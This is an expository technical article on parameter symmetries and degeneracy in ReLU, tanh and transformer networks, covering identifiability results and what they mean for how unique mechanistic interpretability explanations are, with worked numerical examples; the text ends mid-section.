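# Parameter degeneracy, functionally equivalent weights and the uniqueness of mechanistic explanations

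## What does it mean for different weights to compute the same function?

An artificial neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons and many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Its architecture specifies how many neurons there are, in how many layers, and which of them connect. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Once training stops, the weights and the architecture together determine what the network computes on every input.

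Many different settings of the weights make the same architecture compute exactly the same function, and many more make it compute nearly the same one. This is called parameter degeneracy. It matters for research on training and on how well networks perform on new data. It has also become a concern in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs by studying their internal parts. If a vast number of weight settings produce the same behaviour, an explanation based on one of them might describe little more than details that arose by chance during training.

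### A network with two neurons

The smallest useful case has one input x, one output, and a single "hidden" layer of neurons in between. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by an incoming weight w, adds a constant b (the bias, which counts among the weights here), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z): it returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by an outgoing weight a and adds up the results. Take the network

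f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x − 4).

Of the network's two neurons, A has incoming weight 2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3, and B has incoming weight 1, bias −4 and outgoing weight −1. These six numbers, in order, are the coordinates of one point in a six-dimensional parameter space. Neuron A contributes nothing until x reaches −½, then adds a slope of 3 × 2 = 6. Neuron B contributes nothing until x reaches 4, then subtracts a slope of 1. The graph is therefore flat at zero until x = −½, climbs with slope 6 until x = 4, and climbs with slope 5 after that.

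Now we swap the neurons, so that A's three numbers and B's three numbers trade places. We then multiply A's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The table shows the calculation for the input x = 5, where both neurons are active.

| Weights | First place | Second place | Output at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3·ReLU(11) = 33 | −ReLU(1) = −1 | 32 |
| After the swap | −ReLU(1) = −1 | 3·ReLU(11) = 33 | 32 |
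| After the swap and the rescaling | −ReLU(1) = −1 | 0.3·ReLU(110) = 33 | 32 |

The two sets of weights give the same output for every x, not just x = 5. The swap only reorders the terms of a sum, which does not change the total. The rescaling has no effect because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c, so the factor of 10 on the way into the neuron cancels the factor of one tenth on the way out. A negative factor would change the function. With −10 in place of 10, neuron A would receive −110 at x = 5, ReLU would return 0, and the network's output would fall to −1.

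The rescaling works with any positive factor, so the equivalent points form a continuous curve in parameter space. The swap jumps to a separate point, and the points in between are generally not equivalent. Halfway between the original and the swapped weights, for example, both neurons have incoming weight 1.5, bias −1.5 and outgoing weight 1, and the output at x = 5 is 12. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write out both changes for a hidden layer of any width. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten neurons) and one free scaling factor per neuron. Transformations that leave the function unchanged are called parameter symmetries, and other architectures have further ones.

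*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), uses the term "realization map" for the map that takes a point θ in parameter space to the function the network computes with those weights. All the points that the map sends to the same function form that function's fiber. The three rows of the table belong to one fiber. Since a fiber can have more than one member, the map is many-to-one, and knowing the function perfectly is not enough to determine which weights produced it.

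### Three strengths of equivalence

Whether two sets of weights compute the same function depends on which inputs count and how closely the outputs must match. Deng and colleagues define two networks as functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in that set.

The strictest definition requires two sets of weights to give the same output for every possible input. The swap and the rescaling both meet it, so no experiment that only feeds inputs to the network and records outputs could tell the three versions apart.

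A weaker reading requires agreement only on a finite set of inputs, such as the training examples. Suppose the data for the small network are x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Neuron B outputs 0 on all four, so its outgoing weight could change from −1 to 50 and the network's outputs would still be 3, 9, 15 and 21. At x = 5, however, the altered network gives 33 + 50 = 83, where the original gives 32. Requiring agreement only on the data therefore allows a much wider range of weights than requiring agreement on every input, and some of these weights can give very different outputs outside the data.

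Then there is approximate equivalence. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure closeness with what they call the behavioural loss. For original weights θ* and altered weights θ it is

L_B(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the n inputs in the dataset: the average squared difference between the altered outputs and the original ones. A behavioural loss of zero means exact agreement on the data. If neuron A's outgoing weight goes from 3 to 3.01, the four outputs above shift by 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, and the behavioural loss is 0.0021. Whether that counts as "the same function" depends on a tolerance that somebody has to choose.

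Bushnaq and colleagues allow some tolerance because training stops after finitely many steps, and they treat the result as an algorithm of interest plus some noise that nobody needs to explain. Their example is a small network trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), which performs better when researchers remove certain parts. On this view, if two such networks behave identically after those parts are removed, they should count as the same before the removal too. How to set the tolerance remains open, but they suggest fitting it to the question being studied. For several networks trained on one task from different random starting points, it might be about as large as the variation between them. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with many equivalent parameter settings, provides the mathematics for how much the weights can vary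 within a given tolerance.

Equal performance is a weaker condition than any of these. Training loss measures a network's average error against the correct answers. Two networks can have the same average error but make their mistakes on different examples, in which case they compute different functions even on the training data. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues compare a network's outputs with those of the original network rather than with the correct answers.

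The distinction matters when researchers compare separately trained networks. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* describes an experiment with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. The researchers trained 50 networks on each of several tasks, stopped them all near the same error, and compared their weights, internal dynamics and behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. On harder tasks, the networks were more alike in their dynamics and behaviour, while their weights were further apart. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to difference in behaviour, as the rescaled neuron already suggests. But the networks were matched only on error, so the result does not bear directly on networks that compute exactly the same function.

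### What a mechanism-level description adds

A function assigns an output to each input. A mechanism-level description specifies which internal parts of the network turn the input into the output, what each part contributes, and how they interact. The account of neurons A and B above, in which one adds slope starting at −½ and the other removes some starting at 4, is a very small example.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a task that shows how different procedures can compute the same function. The task is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. One procedure sorts the list and checks whether the result is 1 to n in order. Another looks for duplicates, since n entries drawn from the numbers 1 to n must include all of them if none repeats. Both procedures give the right answer on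 every list, but their intermediate steps differ, so someone who wanted to interfere with them would have to do so in different places. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six such procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, as transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Nobody writes a large trained model's procedure in advance, so researchers have to find it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found groups of internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity that a person can label, for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". In their account, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". To test this, they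 suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is reasonable evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that the description is complete, because the model also uses a more direct shortcut and the researchers traced the features in a simplified replacement model before running their tests in the real one.

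Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is a simple algorithm that follows the network's internal computation, and the "where" is the neurons or patterns of activity that carry each of the algorithm's variables. Two explanations can agree on one and differ on the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for judging explanations. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that an explanation reproduce the network's outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires its steps to match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. If a network solves the permutation task by counting, an explanation that describes it as sorting would have behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness.

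### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different probability distributions of the observable data. If two values produce the same distribution, even unlimited data cannot determine which one is true.

Suppose an observed quantity y equals a·b·x plus random noise, where a and b are unknown. The values a = 2, b = 3 predict the same observations as a = 1, b = 6, so neither a nor b is identifiable. Their product is identifiable, because enough data will show that it is 6. Identifiability often fails only partially in this way, and it is then useful to ask what remains fixed. Similarly, rescaling neuron A changes all three of its numbers, but the slope it adds (3 × 2 or 0.3 × 20) stays at 6 and the point where it switches on stays at −½.

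Neural network research has adopted both the idea and some of the vocabulary. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) calls weights that encode the same function "observationally equivalent", a term statisticians use for parameters that no data can distinguish. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) examines when a function determines a network's weights up to reordering of neurons and positive rescaling. No method could recover the weights more precisely from the function alone, because these changes leave the function unchanged.

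Méloux and colleagues extend the concept of identifiability from weights to explanations. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity. A finding of non-identifiability therefore depends on the standards used, and stricter standards might reverse it. Identifying weights means recovering a point in parameter space from the function, whereas identifying an explanation means recovering an algorithm and its location from the whole network, both its internals and its behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cautions that identifiability is so far only a conceptual analogy when applied to explanations, because interpretability researchers have not yet framed their questions as explicit problems of statistical inference.

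### One set of weights, fully known

A statistician concerned with identifiability must infer unknown parameters from data. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers studying a trained network know its weights and architecture exactly, can compute every intermediate value, and can intervene at any point with arbitrary precision, yet they still struggle to understand how the network works.

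That makes the worry about degeneracy puzzling. The two-neuron network has an incoming weight of 2. It could have had a weight of 20 instead, but it is unclear why that would make an explanation of its actual weights ambiguous. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless regard degeneracy as a central problem for reverse engineering. They give the example of the attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. Two of its weight matrices, W_O and W_V, affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs would produce the same output. A sceptic can reply that the trained model contains one particular pair, which anyone can look up.

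Two networks with different weights may not work in the same way inside, even if they compute the same function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed that the internal activity of two-layer linear networks can differ when the function is the same, and can be similar when the function differs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found the same for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They measured how similar the hidden activity was for each pair of inputs, and found that these patterns of similarity could be almost uncorrelated between networks with exactly the same function. However, activity is only part of a mechanism, and a neuron whose values are ten times larger may still be doing the same job.

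The other question is whether a single network with fixed weights admits several descriptions that meet the same standards. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched all of its sub-networks, or circuits, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit allowed, on average, 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. These numbers reflect a permissive test, since a circuit qualified if it gave the right outputs when cut out of the network, whether or not the intact network relies on it.

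Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for something similar in small pre-trained language models. For each of a set of two-step questions, he selected 12 neurons and overwrote the activity of every possible subset of them (4,096 in all) with values from a simpler question. Where overwriting all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could often each do so alone: in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Two such subsets need not be rival explanations, since a single mechanism might contain redundant neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct circuits with identical functions in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and explicitly distinguishes this kind of multiplicity from the non-uniqueness of the weights. The number of weight settings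 that compute a network's function need not indicate how many good descriptions the network has.

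## Which changes to the weights never change the function?

The swap and the rescaling leave the two-neuron network's function unchanged whatever its six weights are. They depend only on the architecture, not on the data. Applying two such changes in a row gives another such change, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of transformations with these properties a group.

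Nearly all the known changes that preserve the function multiply by an invertible matrix M on the way into some part of the network and by its inverse, M⁻¹, which undoes M's effect, on the way out. The function stays the same if applying M before whatever lies in between gives the same result as applying it after. This holds for every invertible matrix in some parts of a network, but for only a few in others. A large network inherits the symmetries of all its parts, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey, so it makes sense to go through the parts one at a time.

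### Layers of neurons

A hidden layer of n neurons, together with its outgoing weights, computes Aσ(Wx + b), where W holds the incoming weights with one row per neuron, b holds the biases, A holds the outgoing weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. If we replace W by MW, b by Mb and A by AM⁻¹, where M is an invertible n × n matrix, the output becomes AM⁻¹σ(M(Wx + b)). This equals the original output whenever σ(Mz) = Mσ(z) for every z.

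If M only reorders the neurons, this holds for every σ that applies the same function to each neuron, because shuffling a list of numbers before or after applying that function gives the same result. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and these multiply across layers, so two hidden layers of ten neurons each have about 13 trillion combined orderings. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, restates this in terms of volume. Sorting the neurons of a single hidden layer by their biases doesn't change the function, so if the weights have a fixed maximum size, a region with 1/n! of the volume of parameter space contains weights for every function the network can compute.

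Positive rescaling requires ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0, which also holds for "leaky" ReLU (a version with a small slope in place of zero for negative inputs). Rescaling gives one free dimension per neuron. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, does not allow rescaling, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights can all change sign together. A layer of n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings when reorderings of the neurons are included, which is about 3.7 billion for ten neurons. The sigmoid function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) also allows the sign flip if the next layer's bias is adjusted. Since s(−z) = 1 − s(z), we have a·s(z) = a − a·s(−z), and the bias can absorb the constant a.

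If a network applies W and then A with no nonlinearity between them, replacing W with MW and A with AM⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible n×n matrix M, because AM⁻¹MW = AW. M has n² entries, and small changes to an invertible matrix leave it invertible, so the set of possible M has n² dimensions.

| Between the two weight matrices | Which M pass through | Size for n neurons |
|---|---|---|
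| Nothing | Every invertible matrix | n² dimensions |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reorderings and positive rescalings | n! orderings, n dimensions |
| tanh | Reorderings and sign flips | 2ⁿ·n! settings |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Reorderings | n! orderings |

### Values and outputs in an attention head

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in a text. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An attention head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x from the vector x at each position. Each of these is a list of d numbers. The head scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and dividing by √d. For each query, the softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1. The head then averages the values, weighted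 by these fractions, multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream.

The values therefore go through only linear operations. Applying a matrix M before or after averaging them gives the same result. If MW_V replaces W_V and W_O M⁻¹ replaces W_O, the product W_O M⁻¹MW_V is still W_O W_V. For example, if d = 2, the value is (3, 5) and M adds the first coordinate to the second, the head now carries (3, 8). The new output matrix subtracts the first coordinate from the second, then applies W_O. The second coordinate has a different meaning, but the head writes exactly the same vector to the stream.

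For d = 128, a common size, M has 128² = 16,384 free entries. If W_V has full rank, meaning that none of its rows is a combination of the others, different choices of M always give different weights.

### Queries and keys

Queries and keys affect the head only through their dot products. Apart from the factor √d, the score between a query from x and a key from y is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, where the superscript T turns columns into rows. Replacing W_K by MW_K and W_Q by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q inserts M⁻¹M between W_Qᵀ and W_K, where it cancels. This adds 16,384 dimensions, for a total of 32,768 per head. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, the head's four matrices contain about 2.1 million weights, so one dimension in 64 has no effect on what the model does.

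This count assumes that the head compares queries and keys directly, but in most current language models it does not. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer has to add information about position. The original design added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the input vectors. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the symmetries unchanged, because it changes only the head's input. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which has largely replaced it, acts inside the head. It groups the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. The score for a query at position s and a key at position t becomes xᵀW_QᵀR(t − s)W_K y, where R(t − s) is the rotation for the distance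 between them.

With M inserted, the middle of the expression becomes M⁻¹R(t − s)M. This equals R(t − s) at every distance only if M commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. Most matrices do not commute with them. For example, suppose a matrix doubles the first coordinate in one plane. Starting from the point (1, 0), doubling and then making a quarter turn gives (0, 2), while turning first and then doubling gives (0, 1). A matrix that doubles both coordinates does commute with the turn, and so does any other rotation of the same plane. M can only rotate each plane by its own angle and scale it by its own positive factor. It cannot mix planes, because they turn at different speeds.

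A head with d = 128 has 64 planes, so RoPE reduces the query-key freedom from 16,384 dimensions to 128. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives this count and adds that if m planes turned at the same speed, they could mix and would together have 2m² dimensions instead of 2m. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a way to rotate a model's internal coordinates so that rounding its numbers causes less error. The method rotates the values but not the queries and keys, because RoPE leaves them only one angle per plane, which is too little freedom to be useful.

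Some models also normalise queries and keys. In the version in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), the head divides each query by the root mean square of its entries, multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain, and does the same to each key before taking the dot product. A vector and any positive multiple of it become identical after the division, as *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) observes, so doubling W_Q no longer requires halving W_K. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which makes this slightly inexact.) But a matrix that stretches some directions more than others now changes the divisor, so it no longer cancels. If all the gains are equal, a head with RoPE keeps its 64 angles and also has two independent overall scales, but unequal gains can remove the angles as well.

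| One head with d = 128 | Query-key dimensions | Value-output dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position encoding, or sines and cosines added to the input | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| RoPE | 128 | 16,384 | 16,512 |
| RoPE and normalised queries and keys, equal gains | 66 | 16,384 | 16,450 |

The value-output freedom is untouched throughout, since neither RoPE nor this normalisation acts on the values.

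A layer adds up the outputs of its h heads, so the heads can be reordered in h! ways without changing the function. Many models save memory by letting a group of query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. All heads in the group must then use the same M, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows for simple rescalings and *GaugeQuant* shows for rotations. With RoPE and 32 query heads in eight groups, the layer has 8 × 16,512 = 132,096 free dimensions, compared with 528,384 for 32 independent heads. Tran and colleagues prove that an ordinary attention layer has no symmetries beyond these for almost all weights, as do Wang and Wang (2026) in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*.

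### The rest of the transformer

Attention heads and neurons communicate through the residual stream, which can be rotated or reflected without changing the network's function, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Before each layer reads from the stream, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard size. The common RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Leaving the gains aside, RMSNorm(Gx) = G·RMSNorm(x) for any rotation or reflection G, because G does not change the vector's size. The function therefore stays the same if one applies G to everything that writes to the stream, starting with the embeddings that turn words into vectors, and applies G⁻¹ wherever a layer reads. A stream with D coordinates has D(D − 1)/2 dimensions of rotation, about 8.4 million for D = 4,096. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling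 Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, add an overall scale factor, which the normalisation removes. All layers share one stream, so the whole network gets a single G. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, rotates each block differently, but it has to insert an extra matrix into the stream between blocks, which a standard transformer does not have.

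The gains complicate this, because they multiply each coordinate separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps them in place and finds that only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates remain. This is consistent with the larger figure, because multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix and setting them all to 1 also preserves the function, and any rotation can then be applied.

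The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in the stream where all coordinates are equal. As a result, even flipping the sign of one coordinate can change the network's function. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). If flipping the second coordinate preserved the function, (3, −1) would become (1, 1), but it also becomes (1, −1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the remedy introduced by *SliceGPT*, which is to build the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices and so turn the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. Rotations that keep the equal-coordinate direction fixed work even without this step.

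A transformer's feedforward layers have much less freedom than its heads. With GELU, their neurons can only be reordered, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). Many newer models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies a "gate" that has gone through a nonlinear function by a purely linear quantity. The linear quantity can be multiplied by any nonzero factor if the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. The gate has no such freedom, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes, because its nonlinear function does not scale in proportion to its input. This leaves one dimension of freedom per neuron, the same as for ReLU, but here the factor may also be negative.

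Another symmetry comes from the softmax at the end of a language model, rather than from inserting a change and undoing it. Softmax turns one score per word into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the softmax fraction by the same factor. If the final matrix has its own weights, adding any fixed vector to all of its rows shifts every score equally, which gives another D dimensions of symmetry.

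### Isolated copies and connected surfaces

Reorderings and sign flips are discrete changes. Each one, like the swap of neurons A and B, moves the weights to a separate point in parameter space. Rescalings, rotations and changes of basis are continuous, so the equivalent weights they produce from any starting point form a connected surface. A generic ReLU layer with ten neurons has both kinds of symmetry, which together produce 3,628,800 separate copies of a ten-dimensional surface.

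Some continuous families of equivalent weights are disconnected. Any continuous path between two invertible matrices whose determinants have opposite signs passes through a matrix with determinant zero, which has no inverse. The equivalent value and output matrices of a single head therefore form two disconnected surfaces of 16,384 dimensions each. Only continuous symmetries give degenerate directions at a given point, because discrete symmetries multiply the number of equivalent points without making the function less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

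Weights on the same surface compute the same function, but further training can affect them differently. Deng and colleagues describe a quantity that idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, never changes: the sum of a ReLU neuron's squared incoming weights, including the bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For neuron A in the earlier example this is 2² + 1² − 3² = −4, and after the rescaling by 10 it is about 500, so the two versions would never reach the same weights, however long they trained. Among equivalent weights, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours those for which this difference is zero. On its own, it would scale A's incoming weights up by a factor of about 1.16. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, no standard training algorithm treats equivalent transformers equivalently.

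One way to test how much of the difference between separately trained networks comes from these symmetries is to average the weights of two networks in varying proportions and record how far the loss rises between them. Tran and colleagues repeatedly retrained only the first attention layer of small image and text transformers. Putting the heads in matching order still left roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the rise in loss. Also undoing the change of basis inside each head reduced it to between 7 and 12 per cent, so most of the apparent disagreement between the retrained layers came from the choice of coordinates.

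The result did not hold for whole networks retrained on large datasets, where a clear rise remained. Li and Shen reduced the rise to nearly zero for language models with 160 million weights, and to a small amount for models with more than a billion, by including rotations of the residual stream and letting both networks adjust. The remaining rise is hard to interpret because it could reflect either a real difference between the networks or a poor match between them. Tran and colleagues point out that nobody has a general way to certify that a match is the best possible.

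### Symmetries beyond the standard list

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call a list of symmetries complete if it connects every two settings of the weights that compute the same function. The standard list for ReLU networks, reordering neurons and positive rescaling, is incomplete. A neuron ReLU(ax + b) always outputs zero when a = 0 and b = 0, and also when a = 0 and b = −1, but rescaling can't connect these settings because no positive factor turns 0 into −1. Such "hidden" symmetries exist only at particular weights. Deng and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of smooth transformations, only reordering and positive rescaling preserve the function across the whole parameter space of a ReLU network.

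More changes count as symmetries if they don't have to preserve the whole function. The survey describes some that preserve the training loss but not the function. For example, if the loss depends only on the dot products between a network's outputs for different inputs, rotating all the outputs together changes every output but not the loss. Other changes preserve the outputs only on a chosen batch of data, and these are so varied that deriving them by hand for each architecture is impractical.

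Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, automate the search for weight changes that preserve the function. Their method jointly learns a set of matrices that specify very small steps and a second neural network that maps a step, the current weights and a batch of data to new weights. Training penalises any change in the original network's outputs and any mismatch between taking two steps in succession and taking the combined step at once. Another penalty rules out the trivial solution of leaving the weights unchanged.

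In checks against known answers, the method recovered the changes of basis and rescalings of small linear and ReLU networks, and a separate, simpler solver recovered families of symmetries with up to eight dimensions without being given the number in advance. The new symmetries that the researchers report depend on the data. In a three-layer tanh network, the method learned to change the first and last weight matrices together while the middle one stayed fixed, and the outputs on 24 chosen inputs drifted much less than under random changes of similar size. Other learned symmetries work by compensation within a layer. One neuron changes, and the outgoing weights of others change to keep the sum fixed. The two-neuron network can compensate in this way if its output has to be preserved only at x = 5. Raising neuron B's incoming weight from 1 to 2 changes its contribution from −1 to −6, and raising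 neuron A's outgoing weight from 3 to 38/11, about 3.45, changes its contribution from 33 to 38. The output at x = 5 is still 32, but at x = 0 it has risen from 3 to 3.45. Preserving the output on k inputs generally takes k compensating neurons, so this kind of symmetry needs a layer with more neurons than there are inputs on which the output must stay fixed.

The researchers then applied the method to feedforward layers in two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1B, they protected the outputs on a single passage of 16 tokens (words or word fragments). The learned change moved the selected weights by a median of 0.069 per cent and disturbed the protected outputs about 129 times less than a random change of similar size. Removing the compensating part of the learned change made the disturbance 49 times larger. This is good evidence that the method finds the compensation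 in a real model, but the change was very small and the outputs were protected on only one short passage.

These results don't settle whether transformers have further symmetries that hold for every input. The completeness proofs for attention cover single layers, and Tran and colleagues know of none for a whole deep network, where a change in one layer might cancel a change in another in a way that a list of each part's symmetries would not include.

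## When does the function determine the weights?

The symmetries described so far preserve the function of every network with the right architecture. The converse question is whether two networks of the same shape that compute the same function must be related by such symmetries. For the two-neuron network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x − 4), the graph of the function is enough to show that they must.

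A neuron with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight a puts a kink in the graph at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by a·|w|. This graph has kinks at −½ and 4, with slope changes of 6 and −1, so each neuron must produce one of them. Both neurons must be active to the right of their kinks, because the graph is flat on the far left. If one neuron were active on the left, the slope there would be −6 or 1, and if both were, it would be −5. The graph therefore determines the weights except for the order of the neurons (the swap) and how each slope change splits into an incoming and an outgoing weight (the rescaling).

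### From tanh to ReLU

Mathematicians first proved general results of this kind in the early 1990s, for smooth activation functions such as tanh. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) traces the subject back to Héctor Sussmann, who linked the problem to network size in 1992. A network is reducible if a smaller network of the same kind could compute exactly the same function, and its superfluous neurons can then vary freely. Sussmann gave conditions under which the smallest network for a function is unique up to the standard symmetries. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved a uniqueness result for tanh networks of any depth. Under a few conditions that almost all weights satisfy, two such networks that compute the same function have the same number of layers and neurons, and the same weights up to reorderings and sign flips.

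These methods did not carry over to ReLU. According to *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), earlier complete classifications required an analytic activation function, one whose values on any small interval determine it everywhere. ReLU is not analytic. Its values for negative z are all zero and do not determine its values for positive z, so a neuron that is off contributes nothing to the output. Proofs for ReLU networks use the kinks instead.

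In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed that if no layer of a deep network is wider than the one before it, the function determines some settings of the weights up to reordering neurons and positive rescaling, at least among settings without special coincidences. The same year, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording gave a procedure for reconstructing a deep network from its kinks. It works for layers of any width, but requires each neuron's kinks to cross those of every neuron in the neighbouring layers.

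### A theorem for deep ReLU networks

Joachim Bona-Pellissier, François Bachoc and François Malgouyres proved a theorem with different conditions in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*. If two networks have the same number of layers and neurons and give the same outputs on some region of input space, their weights are the same up to reordering and positive rescaling, provided both networks meet the following conditions in every hidden layer.

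- No neuron's incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other neurons in its layer. A layer therefore cannot have more neurons than the layer before it. If the widths never increase, almost all weights satisfy this condition.
- Every neuron switches between off and on somewhere inside the region.
- Wherever a neuron switches, the change reaches the output.
- The kinks produced by later layers never line up to form a complete straight boundary across the region.

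The last condition is easiest to see in an example from the same work, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons:

f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1) + ReLU(2·ReLU(y) − ReLU(x) + 2).

With two inputs, kinks form lines in the plane. The first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), which switch along the two axes. The first neuron of the second layer switches where ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) = 1. Below the x-axis, where ReLU(y) is zero, this is the vertical line x = 1. Above the axis it becomes the diagonal x = y + 1. The boundary of the other second-layer neuron also bends at the axis, from x = 2 to x = 2y + 2. A map of all the kinks therefore shows two complete straight lines from the first layer and two bent lines from the second.

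The proof generalises this. The complete straight boundaries identify the first layer, because the position of each one gives a neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues fix the size of that factor by rescaling every neuron's incoming weights to length 1, and the conditions rule out the wrong sign. Once the first layer is known, its outputs are the inputs to a network with one fewer layer, and the same argument is repeated up to the output.

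Two networks that meet the conditions and agree on the region therefore agree everywhere. If a network meeting the conditions generated the data, any other network of the same shape that meets them and has zero expected error must have the same weights, up to the two symmetries. Zero error on a finite set of training examples is not enough, because the region must have some volume.

### How uniqueness fails

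Duplicate neurons are the simplest exception. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and have outgoing weights a and 3 − a, their sum is 3·ReLU(x) for every a, so weights of 1 and 2 give the same function as 1,000 and −997. The same holds when one neuron's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's. A single neuron could replace both, so the network is reducible. This line of equivalent weights includes a = 0, where the first neuron is disconnected from the output and its incoming weight and bias can take any values.

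A neuron can also be dead, meaning it never turns on. A first-layer neuron is dead for all inputs only if its incoming weights are zero. Deeper neurons can be dead with nonzero weights, because their inputs are the outputs of other ReLU neurons, which are never negative. If u and v are two such outputs, ReLU(−2u − 3v − 1) is always zero, and it stays zero under any small change to its weights and bias. A dead neuron's outgoing weights can change by any amount without affecting the function, so the network is again reducible.

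Neurons that stay on or stay off across all the data cause a similar problem, but here the freedom in the weights depends on which inputs are considered. In the earlier example, neuron B was off at all four data points, so its outgoing weight could take any value. The weights of a neuron that is always on can also be undetermined. On inputs of 1 or more, ReLU(x + a) − a equals x for every positive a. On inputs below 1, different values of a can give different outputs. At x = −5, the output is −2 if a = 2 and −5 if a = 10.

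In deeper networks, a later layer can hide a kink even when every input counts. For every positive a,

ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − a − 1) = ReLU(x − 1).

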